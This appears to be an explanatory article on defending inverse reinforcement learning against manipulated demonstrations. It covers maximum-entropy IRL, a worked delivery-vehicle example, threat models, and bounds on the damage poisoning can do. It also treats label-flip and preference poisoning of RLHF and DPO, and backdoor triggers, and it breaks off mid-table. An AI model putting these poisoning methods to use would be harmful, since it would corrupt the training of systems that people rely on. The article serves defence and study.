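# Defending inverse reinforcement learning against manipulated demonstrations in high-risk uses

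## How a reward is inferred from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that computes a reward function from recordings of someone doing a task well. A reward function is a rule that scores each action, and IRL looks for one that would explain the recorded behaviour. The developer then trains a system to maximise the computed reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function is given at the start, and the algorithm searches for behaviour that collects a high total score. Ng and Russell published the first IRL algorithms in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

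The method suits tasks that people can perform more easily than they can specify. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), gave the example of driving, where a driver balances several aims but would find it hard to write down exactly how to trade them off. Recordings can also be cheap to collect. Gleave and Toyer, in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), mention that vehicle manufacturers can learn from the way their customers drive. A developer who gathers data like that will not know most of the people who supply it, even though those people together determine what the system will aim for.

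### The terms, and an invented example

In a hypothetical example, a company wants a small delivery vehicle to learn to drive from 1,000 recorded runs, 50 from each of 20 contributors.

A *state* is the vehicle's situation at one moment: where it is, how fast it is moving, where the pedestrians are. An *action* is what the vehicle does next, such as braking or turning left. A *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, and the rule may involve chance. One recorded sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*, and a trajectory offered as an example of the task done well is a *demonstration*. The *reward* is the score for taking an action in a state; adding the rewards along a trajectory gives its *return*. (Many versions of the theory count later rewards for less than earlier ones. The delivery example ignores this.)

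A reward function that scored every state separately would have too many entries to estimate, so the classic methods describe behaviour by a handful of measured quantities, called *features*, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The vehicle's three features are trips completed, close passes to pedestrians, and minutes taken. Their true weights, which the company does not know, are 10, −20 and −1. A five-minute run that completes its trip with no close passes earns 10 − 5 = 5, and a single close pass would reduce that to −15.

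Averaging the feature totals over many trajectories gives the *feature expectations*. Honest contributors in the example average (1.00, 0.02, 5.0), or one completed trip per run, one close pass in every fifty runs, and five minutes per run. Their average return is 10 − 0.4 − 5.0 = 4.6. Because the reward is linear in the features, the average return depend only on the feature averages. A policy whose feature expectations equal the demonstrator's therefore earns the same return as the demonstrator under the true weights, whatever those weights are. This made the approach attractive, because Abbeel and Ng could promise performance close to the expert's even if their algorithm never recovered the expert's actual reward.

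### Maximum-entropy IRL, step by step

Many different policies can produce the same averages, so a further rule is needed to choose among them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) uses a principle from statistics to select the distribution over trajectories that matches the demonstrated averages and has the highest entropy, meaning that it is the most evenly spread. Any other choice would build in a preference that the data don't support. When each action has one certain outcome, the probability of a trajectory under this distribution grows exponentially with its return. A trajectory worth one point more is about 2.7 times as likely, and trajectories of equal return are equally likely.

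The algorithm finds the weights that produce this distribution as follows.

1. Average the feature totals over all the demonstrations.
2. Guess a set of weights. Zeros will do.
3. Compute the *soft-optimal* policy for those weights. The calculation runs backwards from the end of the task. For each action in each state it adds the immediate reward to the value of whatever is likely to follow, and then gives the better actions exponentially higher probability. The best action is the most likely one, and the others keep some chance.
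4. Work out the feature averages that this policy would produce.
5. Move each weight by the difference between the demonstrated average and the policy's average, then return to step 3. Stop when the differences are negligible.

In one line, the update rule is:

new weights = old weights + step size × (demonstrated averages − policy's averages)

If the current policy passes close to pedestrians more often than the demonstrators do, the difference is negative, so the weight on close passes falls and the next policy makes fewer of them. Ziebart and colleagues note that when actions have deterministic outcomes, the fitting problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

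The researchers tested the method on twelve weeks of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles of driving. They modelled the road network with more than 300,000 states and described each route by 22 features, including road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. On 7,403 trips held back from training, the route that the fitted model rated most likely shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route. Before fitting the model, the researchers discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. This was a sensible precaution against faulty equipment and aimless driving, but it would not have removed a plausible trip driven on purpose to mislead.

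When outcomes depend partly on chance, the 2008 version can rate a lucky trajectory as highly likely merely because its return is high. Gleave and Toyer explain that this biases it towards risky behaviour. The later version, maximum *causal* entropy IRL, removes this flaw by letting each choice depend only on what has already happened. Gleave and Toyer call it the most popular formulation of IRL. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) builds on it by extending the same feature-matching constraint to very large populations of interacting agents.

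### What a few false entries do to the average

All these versions use the demonstrations only to compute the average in step 1. Steps 3 to 5 then adjust the weights until the policy reproduces that average, whatever it is.

Suppose two of the delivery company's 20 contributors supply manipulated demonstrations, which are trajectories deliberately added or altered to change what the vehicle learns. Their 100 runs average (1.00, 0.50, 4.6), meaning that every trip is completed, half the runs include a close pass, and the trips are slightly quicker than usual. The contaminated share of the dataset, ρ, is 0.1. The 900 honest runs contain 18 close passes and the 100 manipulated runs contain 50, so the pooled average is 68 in 1,000, or 0.068, compared with 0.02 for the honest runs alone. In general, the manipulated runs shift the pooled average by ρ times the gap between the manipulated and honest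 averages. Here the shift is 0.1 × 0.48 = 0.048.

| | Trips completed | Close passes | Minutes | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest contributors | 1.00 | 0.02 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Manipulated contributors | 1.00 | 0.50 | 4.6 | −4.6 |
| All 1,000 runs pooled | 1.00 | 0.068 | 4.96 | 3.68 |

If the algorithm has reached weights under which its policy averages 0.02 close passes and 5.0 minutes, honest data would give differences of zero and the search would stop. With the pooled data, the close-pass difference is +0.048, which weakens the penalty on close passes, and the difference in minutes is −0.04, which strengthens the penalty on time. Both changes favour faster runs, and they continue until the policy makes 68 close passes in 1,000 runs.

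A shift of 0.048 is much larger than chance would explain. If no run contains more than one close pass, the sampling error of an average of 0.02 over 1,000 runs is about 0.004, roughly an eleventh of the shift. Collecting more data from the same 20 contributors would reduce the sampling error but not the shift, so a dataset ten times as large would still average 0.068. The company sees only the pooled average and has no honest average to compare it with.

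Maximum-entropy IRL accepts trajectories that make no sense as good driving, because it assumes that the demonstrator mostly pursues a high return and sometimes errs at random. Every possible trajectory therefore keeps some probability, and none counts as evidence of bad faith. Gleave and Toyer present this tolerance as a strength, and it is one when the demonstrators are honest human drivers. Even then, the assumption is crude. According to AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), most IRL algorithms rest on one of three simple models of behaviour, all of which amount to noisy optimality and will be wrong in most real situations. A manipulated demonstration fits the model even less well, because its departures from good driving are all in the same direction and so do not cancel out.

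The difficulty remains when a neural network replaces the weighted sum. The update then compares averages of the network's gradient (the direction in which its parameters would have to move to raise the reward) instead of averages of the features, but it still gives every demonstration equal weight. More robust statistics than the mean exist, but the standard algorithm does not use them. In *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations*, Alipanah (2025) found in simulation that contaminating 10% of the demonstrations could be enough to severely degrade the resulting policy.

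### Copying an error and optimising one

*Behaviour cloning*, an alternative to IRL, skips the reward and trains a policy to copy the demonstrated actions directly. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes turning the trajectories into a list of state–action pairs and training the policy to predict the action from the state, as a spam filter learns to predict a label from an email. The policy also learns the demonstrators' faults, such as overshooting turns. Small errors compound, because one mistake can take the learner into a state that no demonstrator visited, where its next prediction is worse.

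IRL was meant to avoid the failures of copied behaviour when conditions change. It infers a reward function, a compact statement of what matters, and *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists as an advantage that this reward can be passed to another agent or used when the problem changes somewhat. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) tested this directly in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They inferred a reward from demonstrations of a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on the inferred reward. The ant turned to face its direction of travel and crawled on its two remaining legs, scoring 130.3 on average. A policy trained only by imitation, which had been nearly optimal on the intact ant, did not move forwards at all and scored −58.8. Training on the true reward gave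 315.5, so the inferred reward was far from perfect. In a second task, the researchers moved a wall in a maze. A new policy trained on the inferred reward found the new route, while the imitating policy headed for the old path, which was now blocked.

None of those demonstrations had been manipulated, but a wrong reward will transfer to new settings just as well as the one that helped the ant.

The delivery vehicle shows how the two kinds of failure differ. This rough calculation assumes that each run contains a single moment at which the vehicle either waits for a pedestrian or squeezes past, and it ignores the few seconds at stake. Under the maximum-entropy model, the odds of the two choices determine the difference in reward between them. If the close-pass rate rises from 0.02 to 0.068, the implied penalty falls from 3.9 to 2.6 in the model's own units, a drop of about a third. If the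 true weight of −20 shrinks by the same proportion and the other weights stay the same, the vehicle learns a weight of about −13.5.

A vehicle trained by behaviour cloning on the same data would squeeze past about seven times in a hundred, in the sort of place where the contributors did. IRL might well do better on those familiar streets, because waiting takes under a minute and the penalty of −13.5 is still heavy enough that a policy trained simply to maximise the inferred reward would wait every time. But suppose the vehicle moves to a new district, where a short cut through a crowded street saves 15 minutes but requires one close pass. Under the true reward, the short cut scores 15 − 20 = −5, so the vehicle should decline it. Under the inferred reward, it scores 15 − 13.5 = +1.5, so the vehicle takes it on every run, even though no contributor, honest or otherwise, ever recorded doing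 so.

A wrong reward can do no harm across a wide range of conditions, then abruptly cause harm where its error is just large enough to reverse a choice. Good behaviour on the streets where the demonstrations were made is therefore weak evidence that the reward is sound.

### Why several rewards fit the same behaviour

Even unmanipulated demonstrations do not determine a unique reward, so there is no single correct reward to compare the inferred one with. If every action has zero reward, all behaviour is optimal, so the zero reward is consistent with any demonstration. Doubling all the weights changes no preference, so (20, −40, −2) ranks the vehicle's options exactly as (10, −20, −1) does. Rewards can also differ by *shaping*, in which a bonus for entering a state is offset by an equal penalty for leaving it. The bonuses and penalties cancel, and the best policy stays the same.

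Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), measured how much freedom remains in the choice of reward. They assumed that the observer knows the demonstrator's policy exactly and that the policy is soft-optimal. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The policy determines only n × (k − 1) of them, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. The remaining n numbers, one for each state, can take any values. Maximum entropy does not remove this freedom, because it chooses among policies that match the data, not among the many rewards that could explain the chosen policy.

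Some of the remaining differences, like the doubling, are harmless, but others matter when conditions change. Fu and colleagues showed that a shaped reward can yield the right policy in the training environment but the wrong one when actions start to lead to different outcomes. They proposed making the inferred reward depend only on the state, which under certain conditions recovers the true reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues proposed observing demonstrators who share one reward but act in two sufficiently different environments or discount the future at two different rates, which also leaves only a constant undetermined. Both methods assume that the demonstrators were pursuing the reward being inferred.

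Situations that the demonstrations never reach are the difficult cases for safety. In the delivery example, every honest run completes its trip, and hardly any run forces a choice between finishing and keeping clear of a pedestrian. A weight of 40 on completed trips would therefore fit ordinary driving about as well as the true weight of 10. But when the vehicle can finish only by passing close to a pedestrian, the run scores 10 − 20 − 5 = −15 under the true weights, so the vehicle should give up the delivery. With a weight of 40, the run scores +15 and the vehicle goes through. The algorithm cannot tell from the honest recordings which weight is correct, so if a manipulated trajectory includes this situation, it is the only evidence the algorithm has about it.

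## Deciding which kinds of manipulation to defend against

A developer cannot guard against every possible change to the data, and a defence that stops one dishonest contributor may not stop an employee who edits the stored files. Security engineers therefore begin with a *threat model*, a written description of the attackers that the defences must withstand. For demonstrations, the threat model must specify who could add or change data, at what stage, how much they could add or change, what they know and what they want to achieve.

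### Who, when and how much

The delivery company's obvious suspects are its 20 contributors. Each supplies 50 of the 1,000 runs, so each dishonest contributor adds 0.05 to the contaminated share ρ. A thief with a contributor's login could contaminate as many runs as that contributor could. A contractor who cleans and stores the recordings could contaminate far more, because the contractor handles all 1,000 runs.

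The company should set ρ by this sort of counting rather than by guessing how common bad faith is. Even if only one person in a hundred would cheat, a single cheater could manipulate a fifth of the data when one person supplies that much.

The share can also grow after collection. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, describes two ways a small contamination spreads. A compromised generative model can produce many false synthetic demonstrations, and a system that learns from its own operation can store the results of an attack as legitimate experience. If the delivery company adds its vehicles' own runs to next year's dataset, the extra close passes will return as company data, which nobody is likely to suspect.

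### Knowledge and aims in the NIST taxonomy

The current reference for classifying these attacks is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Manipulated demonstrations fall under *data poisoning*, which NIST (2025) defines as controlling part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples.

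The taxonomy sorts attackers into three grades by how much they know. A *white-box* attacker knows the whole system, including the training data; a *black-box* attacker knows almost nothing about it; and a *grey-box* attacker knows something in between. Black-box attacks are the most practical to carry out, but NIST recommends white-box analysis for testing a system against the worst case. The delivery company's contributors would be grey-box attackers. They know how their own runs look and can probably guess that the vehicle's designers count close passes and minutes, but they have not seen the other contributors' recordings.

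The aims correspond to three classes of poisoning. NIST defines these classes in terms of a model's predictions, so applying them to IRL requires treating the final policy's action in a given state as its prediction.

| Aim | NIST class | In the delivery example | Would a road test reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General degradation | Availability poisoning | The vehicle drives worse everywhere | Probably, if the testers judge safety independently |
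| A chosen behaviour | Targeted poisoning | The vehicle squeezes past pedestrians on one street | Only on that street |
| A backdoor | Backdoor poisoning | The vehicle drives well until it sees a certain sticker | Only with the sticker in view |

A backdoor attacker needs some control over both the training data and the situations the finished system meets, because someone has to place the trigger, such as a sticker, where the system will encounter it. In *clean-label* attacks, a further subclass, the attacker can alter the examples but not their labels, which in a demonstration are the recorded actions. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) reports clean-label backdoors in behaviour cloning.

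IRL developers cannot rely on standard performance metrics to reveal availability poisoning. According to NIST's taxonomy, developers can usually detect this kind of poisoning by monitoring those metrics, because it lowers them so much. That works for a spam filter, whose developers can check its output against correctly labelled emails, but an IRL developer has no correct reward to check against. Scoring the new policy with the inferred reward would be circular, since the policy was trained to maximise that reward. Someone has to check the policy's behaviour directly, for example by counting close passes.

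### Whole trajectories and single steps

NIST's definition of data poisoning covers both inserted and modified samples. A threat model for demonstrations should list insertion and modification separately, because they involve different people and leave different traces.

A contributor who misbehaves during collection produces a whole trajectory. The vehicle was on the recorded street, and each recorded action led to the next recorded state. Because the file is consistent, no check of the file alone will find a fault. However, the contributor can affect only the runs they supply.

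Someone who edits the stored recordings can change a single step in any contributor's run. If the delivery vehicle records one step per second, 1,000 five-minute runs contain about 300,000 steps. An editor starting with honest data could match the two dishonest contributors' pooled average of 0.068 close passes per run by inserting one close pass in each of 48 runs. That would change 4.8% of the runs and 0.016% of the steps, and the edits could be spread over all 20 contributors. Limiting how much each contributor supplies would not help. But an edited step may contradict its neighbours, for example if a pedestrian jumps two metres from one second to the next, and the altered file will no longer match a copy made at the time of recording.

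A first threat model for the company might therefore read:

Up to two of the 20 contributors, acting together, may submit any runs they can physically drive, so ρ is at most 0.1. They know the three features and the learning algorithm, but not the other contributors' recordings. They may want the vehicle to drive worse in general, or to pass close to pedestrians in particular places. We assume that nobody alters a recording after it is submitted, which the data store's access controls must ensure.

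The last sentence matters as much as the others because it identifies an attack that the learning algorithm will not handle and states who is responsible for handling it.

### An attack on maximum-entropy IRL

Alipanah tested how much damage a ρ of 0.1 could do to maximum-entropy IRL itself, using two simulated grid worlds where an agent moves from square to square towards a goal. In CliffWorld, the route runs beside a cliff. In Four Rooms, the agent has to find narrow passages between rooms, and one square is hazardous.

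| | CliffWorld | Four Rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at the goal | +10 | +1 |
| Penalty for the cliff or hazard | −10 | −3 |
| Penalty per step | −1 | −1 |
| Steps per trajectory | 10 | 50 |
| Loosest similarity bound κ tested | 10 | 30 |
| Repetitions with different random seeds | 30 | 24 |

Every dataset contained 1,000 trajectories. A share 1 − ρ came from an honest expert, modelled as someone who usually but not always picks the best action. The rest were either manipulated or random. The manipulated trajectories followed the policy with the lowest true return among those similar enough to the expert's. Alipanah measured similarity by the Euclidean distance between feature expectations, which could not exceed the similarity bound κ. The random trajectories came from a policy that chose its actions at random but had to respect the same κ. Because both policies could differ from the expert's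 by up to the same distance, any difference in harm between them reflects the direction in which they differed.

Alipanah then used a standard implementation of maximum-entropy IRL to infer a reward from the mixed dataset, and trained a new policy from scratch to maximise it. Alipanah scored that policy with the true reward, which a real developer would not have.

In CliffWorld, 10% manipulated data did about as much damage as 50% random data. At equal shares, the manipulated data did up to three times the damage, so the harm from random data must grow more slowly than its share. Loosening κ made the manipulated data steadily more harmful, while the effect of random data levelled off, because extra freedom does little to make an undirected policy more harmful. The errors in the manipulated trajectories were concentrated near the cliff edge, although nothing in the method singled out dangerous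 squares. The algorithm could then infer that those squares were safer than they were, and the new policy took unsafe short cuts.

The size of the damage depends heavily on κ. Alipanah and Pant (2025) report in *Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities* that manipulating 10% of the data in CliffWorld lowered average return by about 10 units, a severe loss given that the return with honest data was roughly 16. But in the thesis, a drop that large at ρ = 0.1 appears only near the loosest bound, κ = 10. With κ = 0.5, the return stayed at around 8 or better even when all 1,000 trajectories were manipulated. An attacker who has to stay very close to honest behaviour can't do much harm in this setting, however many recordings they supply.

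The manipulated data did less harm in Four Rooms. Alipanah gives three reasons: the larger state space makes it harder to find a deviation that consistently misleads the algorithm, a few bad steps matter less among 50 steps than among 10, and the penalties are milder. The two worlds differ in all three respects, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. In Four Rooms, the manipulated data still did more harm than the random data, but by a smaller margin.

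The study's simulated attacker knew the environment's dynamics, the expert's behaviour and the true reward weights, which is more than almost any real contributor would know. Both worlds were small and discrete, all trajectories had a fixed length, and Alipanah tested only one algorithm, so the numbers do not transfer to a neural-network reward on real streets. Alipanah also tried to detect the manipulated trajectories automatically, which worked better in Four Rooms than in CliffWorld, but this test was only preliminary. The results do not set an upper limit on the damage either, because the attack minimised the average return, and a person who wanted to cause one specific accident would choose different trajectories.

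### How much a feature-matching policy loses

The decline that Alipanah and Pant observed is nearly linear in both ρ and κ, which has a simple explanation when the learned policy reproduces the average features of its data. Here μ denotes the feature expectations, w the true reward weights and V the average true return.

1. The pooled data average (1 − ρ) μ(honest) + ρ μ(manipulated), and the learned policy matches this.
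2. The return is the weighted sum of the features, so the learned policy earns (1 − ρ) V(honest) + ρ V(manipulated).
3. Subtracting this from V(honest) gives the loss:

   loss = ρ × (V(honest) − V(manipulated))

4. The difference in return is w multiplied into the difference in features. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it cannot exceed the length of w times the distance between the two sets of features, and that distance is at most κ. Hence:

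   loss ≤ ρ × κ × ‖w‖

Alipanah used the identity in step 2 to prove that the attacker does best against such a learner by demonstrating the worst behaviour that the similarity bound allows. A defender can therefore estimate the worst case without simulating the learner.

In the delivery example, the honest runs have a value of 4.6 and the manipulated ones −4.6. If a tenth of the data is manipulated (ρ = 0.1), the loss is 0.1 × 9.2 = 0.92, a fifth of the honest runs' value. The features of the honest and manipulated runs differ by 0.48 close passes and 0.4 minutes, a distance of √(0.48² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.625. The weights (10, −20, −1) have length √501 ≈ 22.4, so the bound on the loss is 0.1 × 0.625 × 22.4 ≈ 1.40.

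The actual loss is below the bound because the two contributors' runs were slightly faster than the honest ones, which used up some of their allowance and reduced the loss. To reach 1.40 at the same distance, they would have had to move every feature in the harmful direction in proportion to its weight, by abandoning about 28% of their trips, making about 0.56 more close passes per run and taking slightly longer.

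The formula also helps compare the two grid worlds. With the goal, the hazard and the steps as three features, the weights have length 14.2 in CliffWorld and 3.3 in Four Rooms, so the same κ permits less than a quarter as much loss in Four Rooms as in CliffWorld. On the thesis's curves for κ = 10 with every trajectory manipulated, the return falls by very roughly 95 points in CliffWorld and 25 in Four Rooms. The predicted and observed ratios may agree partly by luck, but their agreement suggests that the milder penalties in Four Rooms explain much of the difference.

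The bound has two practical difficulties. First, κ depends on the units. If the delivery company recorded time in seconds instead of minutes, the same manipulated runs would lie 24 units from the honest ones, and the bound would rise from 1.40 to about 54 while the true loss stayed at 0.92. Features need comparable scales for a single distance to be meaningful. Second, the company knows neither w nor the honest averages. It can put a plausible upper limit on the penalty for a close pass, but it needs some independently checked runs before it can measure κ.

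### Why a newly trained policy can lose more

The formula describes a policy that matches the data's averages. Most developers, like Alipanah, instead train a new policy to maximise the inferred reward, and that policy doesn't have to match those averages.

A matching policy makes the wrong choice about as often as that choice appears in the pooled data, while a maximising policy always makes the higher-scoring choice. If the error in the weights is too small to reverse the ranking, as on the delivery vehicle's familiar streets, the maximising policy does better than the formula predicts. If the error does reverse the ranking, as with the short cut in the new district, the maximising policy makes the wrong choice on every run. The vehicle then loses 5 points per run compared with declining the short cut, more than three times the bound of 1.40.

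The bound does not cover the new district, where nobody recorded a demonstration. But the original streets may also contain a rare short cut of this kind, and a policy that searches for high reward is good at finding them. Alipanah's curves show no sudden collapse, even though the policies there were newly trained. However, averaging over 30 repetitions would smooth out a collapse that came at a different ρ in each. The safest approach is to use ρκ‖w‖ to compare threats and to test separately for reversed choices.

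### When an attacker can force a chosen policy

The attacker in Alipanah's study would accept any bad policy. Forcing one particular policy is harder, and researchers have recently worked out some of the conditions under which it is possible. Their results concern preferences and rewards, so applying any of them to IRL requires a separate argument.

The nearest relative of IRL is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of trajectories, an algorithm fits a reward function to their answers, and a policy then learns to maximise that reward. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) asked how many false comparisons an attacker must add to an existing dataset to make either method learn a chosen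 policy. Their upper bounds, the numbers of false comparisons that are always enough, grow in proportion to the amount of honest data and also depend on how well those data already agree with the attacker's target. If they agree well enough, the attacker doesn't need to add any false comparisons.

The proofs do not show that a large honest dataset protects against attack. For DPO, Nika and colleagues also derive a lower bound, a number below which the attack must fail, but this bound shrinks as the honest data grow and eventually rules out no attacks. They also assume an attacker who knows the environment fully and can construct a pair of trajectories with any desired difference in features.

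An attacker who can only reverse existing answers has less freedom. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied this case for DPO with *log-linear* policies, which give each action a probability that grows exponentially with a weighted sum of features. They proved that reversing one answer shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the current parameters are. The length of this shift is at most 2β, where β is a setting of the training method. To make training end at the target policy, the shifts must cancel the gradient that the honest data produce there. If that gradient has length 10 and β is 0.1, the attacker must reverse at least 50 answers. Reversing that many may still fail, because the available shifts may not add up to the right direction. Deciding whether any combination works is NP-hard in general, although approximate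 searches can succeed.

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, the same three researchers (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) have since proposed a defence that drops the K comparisons whose reversal would shift the gradient most, without trying to guess which ones are false. This limits the effect of any K reversals but adds some error when all the answers were honest.

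Maximum-entropy IRL has the same structure. Its gradient is the demonstrated feature average minus the policy's average, so replacing one of N demonstrations shifts it by the difference in feature totals divided by N. An attacker limited to ρ and κ can move the demonstrated average by at most ρκ, and so cannot make the algorithm settle on a policy whose feature expectations are further than ρκ from the honest ones. For the delivery company, ρκ is 0.0625. Two contributors who keep within κ = 0.625 cannot produce a matching policy that averages 0.10 close passes per run, which would require a shift of at least 0.08. Yet the false runs in the example shifted close passes by only 0.048 and still made a newly trained vehicle take every such short cut in the new district. The guarantee covers the policy that fits the data, and has to be worked out again for the policy the company deploys.

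In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner receives rewards as it practises, and an attacker can alter them. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for when this attack is feasible in environments where rewards and transitions are both linear in a set of features. There must be an altered reward that preserves the value of the actions chosen by the target policy, the one the attacker wants learned, and makes each of those actions better than every alternative wherever that policy goes. Solving a convex quadratic programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem, shows whether such a reward exists. If it does, the attacker can succeed with alterations whose total size grows more slowly than the number of training episodes. If it doesn't, the total must grow in proportion to that number, even against a learner with no defences.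 The structure of some environments therefore makes them resistant, at least to an attacker who insists on one exact policy.

The setting is far from IRL, because the attacker watches the learner practise and alters its rewards as they arrive, whereas demonstrations contain no rewards. The role of the features still carries over. When two actions share the same features, no reward built from those features can distinguish them, however the reward was corrupted. The delivery vehicle's reward has a single weight for close passes, so manipulated runs cannot teach the vehicle to squeeze past pedestrians on one street and wait on another where squeezing past would save the same amount of time. The reward also cannot respond to a sticker, because none of its three features measures one. A reward that a neural network computes from camera images has no such restriction, so its threat model has to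 include chosen behaviours and backdoors. The threat model may have to include them even for the simple reward if a neural network counts the close passes, since someone could have tampered with that network's training data too.

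## Controlling who supplies demonstrations and keeping a trusted set

The delivery company's threat model allows for two dishonest contributors out of 20. The company may not be able to identify those two from their driving alone, without checking who they are, because honest and dishonest contributors could produce the same recordings. Suppose one contributor passes very close to pedestrians in half of their runs. They may sincerely believe that a faster delivery justifies a close pass, they may want to keep clear of pedestrians but misjudge the distance, or they may know what good driving looks like and want the vehicle to learn something else.

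### Why behaviour alone cannot show honesty

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalised this problem. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, the rule that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, habits and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy and must infer both from it. Any reward is compatible with the policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy. More recordings would not help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows the policy perfectly.

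When too many explanations fit, statisticians usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity fails here. They measured it by the length of the shortest computer program that can write the explanation out. Three absurd explanations of the contributor's driving turn out to be about as short as any explanation can be:

- The contributor wants nothing and drives this way anyway.
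- The contributor wants to take exactly the actions they took, and plans perfectly.
- The contributor wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always makes the worst choice.

Each absurd explanation is little more than a copy of the policy, and every correct explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the policy. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner also leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a careful driver from one who wants to hit pedestrians but consistently fails. The proof needs a "reasonable" programming language, because someone could design a language that makes the true explanation very short. The claim that sensible explanations are much longer than absurd ones rests on qualitative arguments.

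Their poker example comes closer to deception. Alice has a strong hand and calls. She may want to win Bob's money and trust the odds, or she may want to lose to Bob to flatter him and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better cards. The two rewards are exact opposites in that hand, but calling is rational under both.

The theorem concerns one person, but with a dataset from 20 people, the company can compare contributors without knowing what each one wants. If 18 of them average one close pass in 50 runs and the other two average 25, the groups clearly differ, though the comparison doesn't show which group drives properly. The two might work in a more crowded district, or an attacker might control the other 18 accounts. Siding with the majority means assuming that most contributors are honest, which the company can't confirm from the recordings. But it can make that assumption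 more likely to be true by controlling who contributes.

Maximum-entropy IRL avoids the theorem by assuming in advance that the demonstrator is noisily optimal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives exact conditions, for the standard models, on how far a real demonstrator can depart from the assumed model before the inferred reward becomes faulty. A manipulator has every reason to exceed those limits, even if an honest driver might stay within them.

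Outside knowledge can resolve this ambiguity. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this in IRL with simulated demonstrators in small grid worlds. Some were optimal, and others were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, with or without random errors. A neural network learned the planner and the reward together. With no outside knowledge, a policy optimal for the inferred reward earned only 2.6% of the highest possible true reward. This rose to 86.4% when the network started from a planner that imitated an optimal agent, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrators were good at the task. When the researchers instead gave the network the true reward for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations, it reached 89.5%. Assuming noisy optimality without learning the planner gave 79.7%, so learning the planner brought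 a modest gain.

The delivery company could imitate the known-reward version by setting tasks where it already knows what good driving is. But Shah and colleagues assume that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks, and their demonstrators were biased, not deceptive. A dishonest contributor who recognises a test can drive well in it and badly elsewhere, so the tests would have to look like ordinary runs. Who the contributor is, where a recording came from, and what trustworthy people do in the same situation are safer evidence because they don't depend on the contributor's cooperation.

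### Identifying contributors

Developers now buy demonstrations from people they never meet. Hadid (2026), in *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India*, reported that people across India film themselves doing chores as training data for household robots. With so many suppliers, a developer may know each one only as an account on a platform.

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts on platforms such as Outlier, where people write and label training data for language models. One seller said he obtained ten verified accounts a day. Another asked an undercover reporter for $70, took the money, demanded more and never handed over the account, so that figure is only a rough guide to the price. The sellers get past identity checks by borrowing a real resident's documents and phone number and routing their traffic through a home internet connection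 in the right country. The checks catch some of them, and a man who said he managed a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

Some delivery drivers also rent out or sell their accounts. Fortune (2025) reported on a trade in Uber and DoorDash accounts in Facebook groups, and Biometric Update's *ID renting big problem for gig economy* describes a 2026 survey in which one in four gig workers had rented or sold access to an account. TransUnion, which produced the survey, sells identity checks and so has an interest in the finding. The workers who spoke to AlgorithmWatch wanted better pay, and nothing suggests they intended sabotage. Whatever the motive, account sharing means that activity can't be reliably attributed to the registered person, as Help Net Security's *Who's on the other end?* points out.

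The delivery company should therefore check the driver's identity at each run as well as at registration. It could hand over the recording equipment in person and compare the driver's face with the registered photograph, within the limits of privacy law. It should also look for accounts that share a device, address, employer or bank account, and treat them as a single contributor.

### How many accounts an attacker needs

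A *cap* is the largest number of runs the company will accept from one contributor. With a cap of 50, an attacker must take over two of the 20 accounts to bring ρ to 0.1, and ten to bring it to 0.5. If the attacker's 500 runs were as harmful as the manipulated runs in the earlier example, they would cancel out the honest ones and lower the average true return of the pooled data from 4.6 to zero.

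An attacker who opens new accounts needs more of them, because the honest runs stay in the dataset. If there are H honest runs and the cap is c, the attacker needs at least

ρH / ((1 − ρ)c)

accounts, rounded up. The table compares the company's present arrangement with a stricter one, in which it recruits 100 contributors and accepts ten runs from each.

| Attacker's method | Target ρ | Accounts needed, cap of 50 | Accounts needed, cap of 10 |
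|---|---|---|---|
| Take over existing accounts | 10% | 2 | 10 |
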